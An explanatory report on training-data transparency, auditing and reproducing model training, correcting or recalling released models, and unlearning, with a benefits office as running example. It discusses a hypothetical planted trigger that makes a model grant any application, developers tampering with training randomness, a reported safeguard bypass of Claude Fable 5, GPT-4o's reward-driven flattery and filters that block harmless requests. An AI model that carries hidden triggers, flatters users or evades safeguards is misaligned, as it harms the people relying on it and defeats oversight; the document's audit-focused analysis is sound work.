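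A developer that scraped 2 million domains would have to list 200,000 under the EU template. A small charity's site about welfare rights could easily rank too low to be listed. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site, but answering is voluntary. Developers also don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources under the template. Its section on user data doesn't cover customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, so the office's past refusals would probably not appear there.

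Many summaries fall short even of this. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised 242 checks that a summary can meet fully, partly or not at all. In January 2026 they found only five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A document about Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary. Its answer to the template's question about public data was that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

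The prospect of fines seems to have produced more summaries, though not very informative ones. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from AI Accountability Lab, a research group that includes two of the paper's authors, reported mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. No provider had said which specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version they had used. If they had, anyone could search that version for a test question or an author's work. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and also includes 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

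The grades measure how well a provider filled in the template. Bria AI's image model, trained only on licensed data, earned an A for usefulness partly because the template requires so little information about licensed data. The graders also cannot check a summary against the training data. The AI Office can order corrections, but the Commission's notice rules out work-by-work checks of what a developer used. In late August the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

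The Californian summaries started out much the same. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general. The judge in xAI's case thought such information could help customers choose between models, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI appealed, and the appeal judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November 2026, as Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

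Voluntary disclosure has been declining. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of major developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new indicators and newly added companies make the two years hard to compare exactly. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports low scores on how they acquired data and what it contains. Despite IBM's high score, AI Accountability Lab lists four of its Granite models among those without a findable EU summary.

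### What outsiders can infer without the data

Membership inference is a way of testing, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular text was in its training data. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the texts in the data, so the tester measures how well the model predicts the text. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln(p) over all tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the loss would be 2.30, and at 0.2 it would be 1.61.

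A low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict. A standard refusal letter would have a low loss even if the model had never processed it. Testers therefore compare the text with similar texts they know were absent from the training data, but these are hard to find when the data is secret. Texts written after training ended are certainly absent, but they also mention newer events and use newer words, so the test may detect when a text was written rather than whether it was in the training data.

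Base rates weaken the evidence further. Suppose a test flags 10% of the texts a model trained on and 1% of those it didn't, and the developer used 50 of an author's 1,000 essays. The test would flag about 5 of the 50 and 9 or 10 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the flagged essays would be false alarms. The author couldn't calculate that fraction without knowing both rates and how many of her essays the developer had used.

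If the model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, that is stronger evidence. Hatta lists extracting training data in this way as another well-documented attack. But the developer may have collected the passage from a quotation on someone else's site, and a model that cannot reproduce a text may still have been trained on it.

Data attribution asks which training examples influenced an output. The direct method is to train the model again without an example and compare the results, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Cheaper methods use gradients. One training step on a document changes the weights by −η·g(doc), where η is the step size and g(doc) is the gradient of the loss on that document. To a first approximation, the step changes the loss on the word "refuse" by

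−η · g(refuse) · g(doc).

In a model with two weights, let g(refuse) be (2, −1), g(doc) be (1, 1) and η be 0.1. The change is −0.1 × (2 − 1) = −0.1, so the document made "refuse" slightly more probable.

This holds for a small step at one point in training, but a real run takes many steps. Also, if the data contains 50 near-copies of a misleading guide to benefits, removing one changes almost nothing, so each copy seems harmless. The method requires the weights and the candidate documents, so an outsider with black-box access can't use it. Evidence from membership inference or attribution can justify asking a court or regulator to inspect the data, but it is a poor basis for a finding against the developer.

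### The inputs that determine the weights

Even complete data is not enough to rebuild a model. According to Hatta, the weights also depend on the training code, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software from the training library down to the compiler, and the type of processor and its connections. The random numbers depend on both the seed and how the software divides the work among machines.

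The order of the training data also affects the resulting model. For example, a model might have one weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example's target. If the first target is 1 and the second is 0, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. With the order reversed, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. The two runs use the same data, code and settings but produce different models.

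Engineers can control most of these inputs. Hatta describes how Chen and colleagues recorded the random numbers from one training run, replayed them in the next, and replaced operations whose results varied. This let them exactly reproduce six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used training library, warn that exact repetition is generally not guaranteed across library versions or processor types. Rounding can differ between set-ups even when everything else is the same.

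Hatta wants AI systems to meet the standard that software developers call a reproducible build. In a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-identical program, so outsiders can check that the published program came from the published code. Hatta proposes seven requirements for artificial general intelligence, by which he means systems that can improve or copy themselves, but he thinks the first five can apply to some degree to current systems.

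1. The developer lists every input in a form that software can read, including the exact training data, the starting weights or their seed, and the training algorithm's internal state at each saved version.
2. The same inputs produce the same weights. Where that is impossible at scale, the developer states how large a numerical difference is acceptable and which statistical test decides.
3. The developer specifies the hardware and software, or supplies software that removes the differences between machines.
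4. Independent organisations repeat the training, or at least re-run the model, and publish hashes of the results.
5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed log of every change, to which it can add entries but from which it cannot remove them.
6. Each modified version remains as reproducible as the one before. Hatta calls this a research target and knows of no design that achieves it.
7. The whole scheme has to be affordable.

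The last requirement limits all the others. Hatta concedes that, at 2026 computing prices, fully reproducing a model with a trillion parameters (weights) is not a meaningful duty for most organisations. He would start with small models for particular fields and let third parties repeat only samples of a larger model's training. In answer to the objection that such duties would favour the biggest companies, he proposes scaling the duties to the size of the model and sharing the checking infrastructure. This approach is reasonable on cost, but the models that affect the most people would get the least complete check.

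### "Substantially equivalent" and identical

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, stopped short of requiring developers to release training data in its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. According to Hatta, a developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a "skilled person" to build a "substantially equivalent" system from the same or similar data. Developers can therefore call a model open source even if they have no right to republish its training data.

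Critics object that similar data is not the source of the model. In ordinary open-source software, the source is the form a programmer would choose to edit. The Software Freedom Conservancy argues that a description of data doesn't meet that standard, and that the definition doesn't ensure that others can reproduce the process that built the system. Some members of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes free software, say their own rules would exclude most models that qualify under the definition. Hatta, who took part in discussions of the definition, agrees that descriptions are not enough for reproducible builds.

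One way for an audit to distinguish access to training data from rebuilding a model from it is to compare what a successful check of each kind rules out. A hidden fault is a good test case for this comparison.

Suppose the developer planted a trigger phrase that makes the model grant any application. A skilled person who rebuilt the model from similar data would get a system without the trigger. The two systems would perform alike on every ordinary test, so they would count as substantially equivalent and the trigger would go unnoticed. If a rebuild from the published materials were bit-identical, auditors would know that those materials produced the model, including the trigger, and could search them for its source.

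A bit-identity check fails if a single digit differs, whether the cause is a planted behaviour or a different processor. Hatta's second requirement therefore allows a numerical tolerance, but a small deliberate change could also fall within that tolerance.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework goes further than the Open Source Initiative. The highest of its three tiers calls for 17 components, including raw training data, intermediate versions of the model and log files. Hatta points out that even someone who has all 17 may not get identical weights from them.

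### Fully open models and the cost of a rebuild

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus are fully open models. Their developers released the training data or the means to assemble it, along with the code, the weights and intermediate versions saved during training. Outsiders can check whether test questions appear in the training data, or trace a model's fault through the released material, without asking permission.

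Rebuilding such a model takes money as well as access. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the rebuild takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours and costs almost $9 million. On the same assumptions, a model with 8 billion weights would cost about $1 million, and one that used a trillion weights for every token would cost about $125 million. These figures exclude failed attempts, staff, and the slowdown from making every step repeatable.

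Few organisations would spend $9 million to rebuild a model they can download for free. Hatta cites only seven exact rebuilds, all by Chen and colleagues, and names no large language model that outsiders have rebuilt from its published materials. For now, full openness is more useful for inspecting the data than for repeating the training.

An outsider could check part of the training more cheaply if the developer saved intermediate versions of the model. With 1,000 evenly spaced versions, repeating the training between two consecutive ones would cost about $9,000. The outsider would need both the weights and the training algorithm's internal state from the earlier version.

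### Equally accurate models, different decisions

An inexact rebuild may match the original's accuracy and still decide some applicants' cases differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is wrong. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% of cases, if they make identical errors, to 20%, if they never make the same error. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

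With more models, more people can get a wrong decision from at least one of them. If ten models are each wrong about a different tenth of applicants, each model is 90% accurate, but every applicant gets a wrong decision from one of them.

The benefits office's points rule is an example. Suppose the training files include no applicant who has all three of low income, dependants and savings. One training run produces a model that grants aid to people with low income and dependants unless they have savings. Another run, with a different seed, produces a model that grants aid to everyone with low income and dependants. Both models match every past decision in the files, but they disagree about the refused applicant, who has all three, and the data don't determine which model is right.

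Re-running one model with many sampling seeds would not reveal this, because each model might give the same answer about her every time. The office would have to vary the training, which it could afford to do at the last stage, fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model once on 20,000 letters of 500 tokens each takes about 3 GPU-hours by the same rule of thumb, so 20 versions with different seeds would cost little more than $100. If 9 of the 20 would grant her aid, the refusal depends heavily on chance. Agreement among all 20 would provide only limited reassurance, because they share the same base model and the same letters.

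### Proving which data produced the weights

A developer can make its account of the training checkable without an outsider repeating all of it. The procedure resembles the sealed records of the office's decisions:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the ordered data, the code and the settings. An outside party helps to choose the seed.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and the algorithm's internal state, and publishes a hash of each saved version.
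3. Afterwards, an auditor picks stretches at random, starts from the saved version, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next saved version.

This is a form of the sampling Hatta suggests for large models. How well it works depends on how much of the training the developer falsified. If 10 of 1,000 stretches are false, an auditor has about a 40% chance of finding at least one by checking 50, and about a 97% chance by checking 300. If only one stretch is false, checking 50 gives a 5% chance of finding it. At $9,000 a stretch, 50 checks would cost about $450,000, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit.

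The agreed seed addresses one danger described in the work on undetectable backdoors, that the developer tampers with the random numbers used in training. But a developer who openly lists poisoned documents among billions of others would still pass every check. The proof establishes which data went into training, but someone still has to read that data to find the poisoned documents.

A trusted execution environment could spare the auditor from repeating the training run. It would hash the data as it loaded, run the training and sign a statement linking the data to the finished weights. But training a large model would require a protected cluster of machines. Zero-knowledge proofs are further from practical use, because they are too slow even for most of a finished model's output.

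The last stage, fine-tuning, is again the most practical place to start. The office could require the developer by contract to publish a hash of the base model, keep the 20,000 letters in the order used for training, and let an auditor repeat the fine-tuning on the same type of machine. The auditor would then need only three GPU-hours to check that these letters turned that base model into the one the office uses. The office would still have to take the developer's word for where the base model came from.

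## Changing, rolling back or withdrawing a released model

An auditor may trace the fault in the benefits office's model to mislabelled training letters, but the model keeps missing dependants until someone repairs it. The repair has to reach every copy in use without changing the rest of the system's behaviour. The office then has to find the people it wrongly refused before the repair.

### From a complaint to a repair

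Suppose an adviser at a charity notices that three clients with children received refusals that said "no dependants", and that all three had written in a second language. A complete correction then takes eight steps:

1. The office detects the fault by connecting the three complaints, which had gone to three different officials.
2. It reproduces the fault by running the stored letters many times with the same model version, instructions and settings.
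3. With the developer's help, it locates the cause, which could be a scanner that dropped a page, a badly worded instruction or the model's weights.
4. The office or the developer changes the part at fault.
5. They test whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has got worse.
6. They release the correction, at first for a small share of letters.
7. They notify everyone who relies on the system.
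8. The office revisits the decisions that the fault affected.

Problems with a model are harder for the office to detect than for a chatbot developer. Daily users of a chatbot notice when its answers get worse, but an applicant sees only that her own application was refused, which looks like an ordinary mistake. The office has to look for patterns itself, for instance by comparing how often appeals succeed in different groups.

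Even a developer with many attentive users can struggle to reproduce a fault. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its programming assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

| Change | Intended benefit | What went wrong | Released | Corrected |
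|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower default setting for how long the model reasons | shorter waits | users found the assistant less intelligent | 4 March | 7 April |
| deletion of old reasoning text once a session had been idle for an hour | cheaper resumption | a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had acted | 26 March | 10 April |
| an instruction to keep answers short | fewer words | the quality of the code fell | 16 April | 20 April |

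Each change affected different users on different dates, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most staff sessions. The bug had also passed several human and automated code reviews. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic gives much of the credit to users who sent specific examples it could reproduce.

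Someone who had logged only the name of the model would have found no change at all during these weeks.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI corrected a fault in GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, much faster. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT places before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on 29 April.

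The update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression, and it released the update anyway. A larger trial might not have helped. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a trial that measures approval can record flattery as an improvement.

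OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, could now block a release even when the metrics looked good. It added tests for flattery and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testers and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to find the change subtle.

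These measures didn't stop every odd habit from spreading. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company found the cause only after GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train that personality favoured metaphors about creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting.

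Goblins are harmless, but a model could pick up a prejudice about certain applicants in the same way. Examining the part of the system where a fault is most common can reveal its cause, as it did here. Removing that part may not fix the fault, because training may already have spread it elsewhere.

### Comparing the means of correction

A developer usually has several ways to intervene, and can use a quick one while it prepares a better one.

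| Means | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| restoring an earlier version | about a day for GPT-4o | everyone whom the developer serves | the earlier version's faults come back and later improvements disappear |
| changing the instructions | hours | only products that use those instructions | the tendency remains in the weights, and other behaviour may change |
| adding a filter | under three weeks for the new filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | only requests that pass through it | it also blocks some harmless requests |
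| further fine-tuning | usually longer, because the new weights need full testing | everyone who moves to the new version | it can change behaviour unrelated to the fault |
| shutting off access | hours | everyone whom the developer serves | users lose everything the system did well |

Restoring an earlier version is the easiest correction to trust, because people have already used that version at scale. It works only if the developer has not retired that version and the fault appeared after it. Going back one version would not have rid OpenAI's models of their references to goblins, which had been increasing over several versions.

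OpenAI had removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore had to rely on an instruction in its programming tool, Codex, that told the model to avoid mentioning goblins and similar creatures. It also published a short command that lets users delete the instruction and bring the goblins back. The command is a joke about a harmless habit, but it shows that the model had kept the tendency. If the benefits office corrected a prejudice by instruction, the prejudice could return as soon as someone rewrote the instructions for another reason.

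A filter has the same limitation, because it doesn't change the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and more selective methods, such as editing and unlearning, are meant to change only the faulty behaviour. The table leaves out a measure the office can take on its own, which is to send every letter in a second language to an official until the repair is ready. This is slow and expensive, but it starts protecting the people at risk on the first day.

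### How many tests a repair needs

After the change, the developer has to show that the fault has gone. If the corrected model still fails on a share p of letters, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, as in a black-box audit. Statisticians set this to 0.05 and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Thirty thousand clean tests therefore give a bound of 1 failure in 10,000. At that rate, a service that makes a million decisions a day could still get 100 of them wrong. A single failure among the 30,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

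The formula holds only if the tests are independent. Running 300 letters 100 times each produces 30,000 results, but the developer learns very little from them about letters that differ from those 300.

It also assumes that the test letters resemble the real ones. Suppose 600 of the 30,000 test letters (2%) are by people writing in a second language, and the model passes them all. The bound for this group alone is 3/600, or 1 failure in 200. If such letters make up 10% of real applications, the model could fail on 1 application in 2,000, which is five times the bound for the whole test. The service with a million decisions a day could make 500 wrong ones. The developer can avoid this by testing many more letters from the group that the fault affected.

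The system can perform worse in real use than in tests for other reasons too. Applicants begin to mention a kind of payment that is newer than the test letters. People trying to deceive the system search for inputs on which it fails. The developer may have adjusted the repair until the system handled the test letters correctly, in which case those letters no longer show how it handles unfamiliar ones. The tests may also omit the circumstances that trigger the fault, such as Claude Code's idle sessions.

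Side effects need separate tests. Anthropic spent several weeks testing the instruction to keep answers short before releasing it, and found no decline. When it later removed instructions one line at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. The company now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions. For changes that might reduce quality, it also plans a waiting period followed by a gradual release.

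Testing for discrimination can require data that the developer is not allowed to keep. To check whether a repair has ended unequal treatment by ethnic origin, testers need to know the applicants' ethnic origin, which European law specially protects. The European Union's 2026 regulation lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. They may then have to collect the data again to measure any bias that a later update brings back.

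### Rules for systems that change

Regulators traditionally approve a product as it exists on the day of approval, but AI systems change more often than that approach allows for. GPT-4o, for example, had five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, in which they describe the changes they expect to make, how they will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for software that reads scans might permit retraining on images from new hospitals, provided that the software still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. That plan would not cover using the software to look for a different disease.

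The EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, contains a similar idea. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. An unplanned decision to use the benefits model for detecting fraud would count as a substantial modification, but a yearly round of fine-tuning on new letters, planned and assessed in advance, would not.

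Many changes are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, includes the case of adding agentic capabilities to a general-purpose system. The provider also has an incentive to describe its planned changes so broadly that they cover almost anything. A useful plan therefore needs measurable limits, like the 95% in the example about scans.

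If the office substantially modified the system itself, it would take over the provider's duties, because the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act treats anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system as its provider. Under the 2026 regulation, the original provider must then supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An office that adapts a general-purpose product should check the terms for such a clause, because it could become responsible for a system it cannot examine.

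Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Under the older wording in Hannes Snellman's edition, the Commission had to prescribe a template for this plan in a legal act by 2 February 2026. Under the 2026 regulation, it only has to issue guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of benefits systems will then have three months to apply it before their duties begin.

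When monitoring reveals a breach, the European Commission's text of *Article 20* requires the provider of a high-risk system to immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and to inform distributors and deployers. Withdrawal prevents the system from being supplied to any more offices. Recall applies to offices that already have it, and means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it.

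Authorities can also order these measures. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 79*, a national authority evaluates a system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the provider at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the provider doesn't take adequate action, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

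Fifteen working days is a short time to retrain and test a model, but at 200,000 applications a year, the office would process about 12,000 in that period, and the period starts only after the evaluation. An office that suspects a fault should therefore send doubtful cases to an official without waiting for the order.

The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. It will have limited force for the benefits system until December 2027, because an authority has to find a breach of the Act and most of the relevant duties do not yet apply. A separate power covers general-purpose models and has been in force since the same day. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to discuss other remedies with the provider first.

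The 2026 regulation also changed who supervises AI systems. If the same company develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises that company, and national authorities can ask the Office to act. If a software firm builds the benefits system on another company's model, the national authority remains responsible for the system, although the fault may lie in the model. The firm needs a contract that obliges the model's developer to help, so the regulation requires a written agreement on technical access and assistance.

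### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 widely available on 9 June 2026, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, only to selected partners. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

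The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. The company also says that government researchers tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but the government gave no details of its concern in the order.

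During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. An office that used such a system would have to record which model answered each request, or it might attribute one model's mistakes to the other.

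Because Anthropic ran the model on machines it controlled, it could stop all use within hours, add a filter and bring every user back to the corrected system at once, and no user could keep the old version. But customers could do nothing to keep their own work going. If the benefits office had relied on Fable 5, about 10,000 applications would have arrived during those 19 days with no model to process them. Switching to an untested model could have introduced new faults. An office that depends on a rented model should have a tested substitute, which could be as simple as the points rule and a few officials to enter the facts.

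Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It wanted a transparent procedure set out in law. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, makes the related complaint that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to obtain approval. The essay considers the government's safety concern legitimate, but argues that developers can learn to set safeguards well only from large-scale real use, which a suspension prevents.

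That argument is persuasive for filters that block too much, because frustrated users report them and a mistake does little harm. It is weaker for rare but severe failures, because the real use that reveals them also causes the harm. A limited release to people who agree to take part would provide some of the same evidence with less risk.

Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a common scale for techniques that get around safeguards, to make future decisions less arbitrary. It scores how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first criterion. The scale could help decide whether a weakness calls for a better filter or for withdrawing the model, but the companies writing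 it are the ones that would have to withdraw their models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the relationship between Anthropic and the government after the suspension as a "fragile truce".

### Copies that a developer cannot reach

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 was one of the weaker models that produced the same code. If its weights are public, as those of Kimi K2 are, no government could have suspended it in this way. As a commentator told the Marketing AI Institute after the GPT-4o rollback, a developer cannot roll back an open-source model.

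A developer can remove an open-weight model from its website and publish a corrected version, but people who have the old version are not obliged to replace it. The developer often doesn't know who has a copy, because people pass copies on. In EU law, a recall is any measure that aims to take a system out of service, so a provider could carry out a recall and still leave thousands of copies running.

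Derived models make correction harder. Suppose a company fine-tunes a downloaded model on legal texts, someone else compresses the result, and a software firm builds that version into a product for benefits offices. If the original developer corrects a fault, the firm can't just install the new weights, because it would lose the legal fine-tuning. Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning and compression on the corrected model and test the result. The firm also may not know which original model its product is based on.

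Some copies of a model run on devices that rarely or never connect to the internet, such as a translation device or a machine in a clinic. Even if the developer knows every owner, a correction reaches the device only when someone connects it or installs the update by hand. The developer could build in an expiry date, after which the software stops until it is updated. This would limit how long a faulty version can run, but would also stop working devices in places with no connection. With open weights, users can remove the expiry date.

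Open release offers outsiders a great deal despite this loss of control. They can inspect, re-run and repair the model without anyone's permission. If a developer refused to fix a fault that affected only a few thousand people writing in one minority language, a university could fine-tune the open model for them, and the benefits office could test and adopt that version. No company or government can take the model away overnight, as happened to users of Fable 5. But outsiders can also remove the model's safeguards and share the altered version.

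Whether open weights or the ability to recall a model matters more depends on what the model can do. A model that extracts three facts from a letter does little damage in the wrong hands, and open weights would make its faults easier to find and repair. For a model that could substantially help attackers, the ability to recall it matters much more, because otherwise they could keep using a version with a faulty safeguard permanently. A developer that is unsure can begin with controlled access and publish the weights later, as in Audrey Tang's escrow proposal, but it can't recall weights it has already published.

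### Repairing past decisions

None of these measures helps people the system has already refused. Article 20 requires a provider that corrects a high-risk system to inform distributors and deployers, and in some cases authorities, but it does not mention the people the system made decisions about. The office has to find them from its own records.

Suppose the fault lasted three months, during which the office decided 50,000 applications and refused 20,000. If the office stored the letters, the model version, the instructions and the extracted facts, it can search for refusals where the letter contains a word for "child" but the extracted entry is "no dependants". This might find 600 cases, which officials can read in a few weeks. The search should use a broad list of words in several spellings, since unusual wording caused the fault. Officials should also read a random sample of the other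 refusals to estimate how many cases the search missed.

If the office stored only the word "refuse", it would have to reopen all 20,000 cases or ask every applicant to send the letter again. Asking people to apply for a review is cheaper, but it leaves out those who have moved, have given up, or find official letters hard to understand. The last group would be especially large here, because the fault affected people writing in a second language. The office should therefore reopen the cases it can identify, without waiting for applicants to ask. Even complete records omit people who never applied because they had heard that the office refused families like theirs.

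The office also has to decide what a correction includes. A new decision restores future payments, but the applicant has lost three months of aid and may have borrowed money to pay her rent. Back payments would cover the missing aid, but the office would need a separate rule for interest and other losses.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how large this task can become, even with a very simple calculation. From the mid-2010s, the government compared the fortnightly income welfare recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not seem to match, it could divide the annual income evenly over the year and demand repayment of benefits, unless the recipient could show that the result was wrong.

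Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and received benefits for the other 13. Her annual income was $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. The calculation therefore assigned her $500 in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and produced a debt even though she had reported her income correctly. Anyone who repeated the calculation would have got the same figure, because the error was in the assumption that people earn the same amount all year.

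In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. The next year it announced it would refund debts based wholly or partly on averaged income. To make such refunds, an agency needs a record of how it calculated each debt, as well as the amount. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

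The refunds came years after many of the demands, and they could not undo the distress of people who had to disprove debts they did not owe. Many had complained long before the government stopped the demands. An office can shorten that delay by deciding in advance how many similar complaints will trigger a pause in automated refusals, and by giving someone outside the team that runs the system the authority to order the pause.

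## Removing specific knowledge or behaviour from a model's weights

Pausing automated refusals protects applicants only until the office switches the system back on, so someone eventually has to repair the model. Suppose the developer receives two requests. A former applicant wants their letter, one of the 20,000 used for fine-tuning, removed from the model. The office wants the model to stop reading an unusual word for "child" as "no dependants", a behaviour it learned from many letters rather than one.

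### Why a model has no row to delete

Training a neural network on a letter slightly changes a great many weights, and later training changes them again. The developer therefore can't delete the letter like a row in a database, which can be removed without changing any other row. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that nobody can efficiently measure how one training example affected the weights, partly because every update depends on all the earlier ones.

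The earlier one-weight model, which moves halfway towards each example's target, shows why it is difficult to remove an example's influence. With targets of 1, 1 and 0, its weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.375. Subtracting the 0.5 that the first example added gives −0.125, but training on only the other two examples would have given 0.25. To find the right value, a developer has to repeat the later steps without the first example.

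The habit is harder to remove because no single letter contains it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls such patterns latent information. A developer can remove a document from the training data but has no obvious way to decide which documents make up a pattern.

### Retraining all or part of a model

Training is partly random, so the strict definition of unlearning compares probability distributions over possible models. Let D be the training data without the applicant's letter. Training on D plus the letter and then unlearning the letter gives one distribution, and training on D alone gives another. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) uses the same test to separate exact methods from approximate ones.

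An auditor can't establish that unlearning was exact by inspecting the finished weights, since training with or without the removed data could in principle produce the same weights. The auditor needs a record of how the developer produced them.

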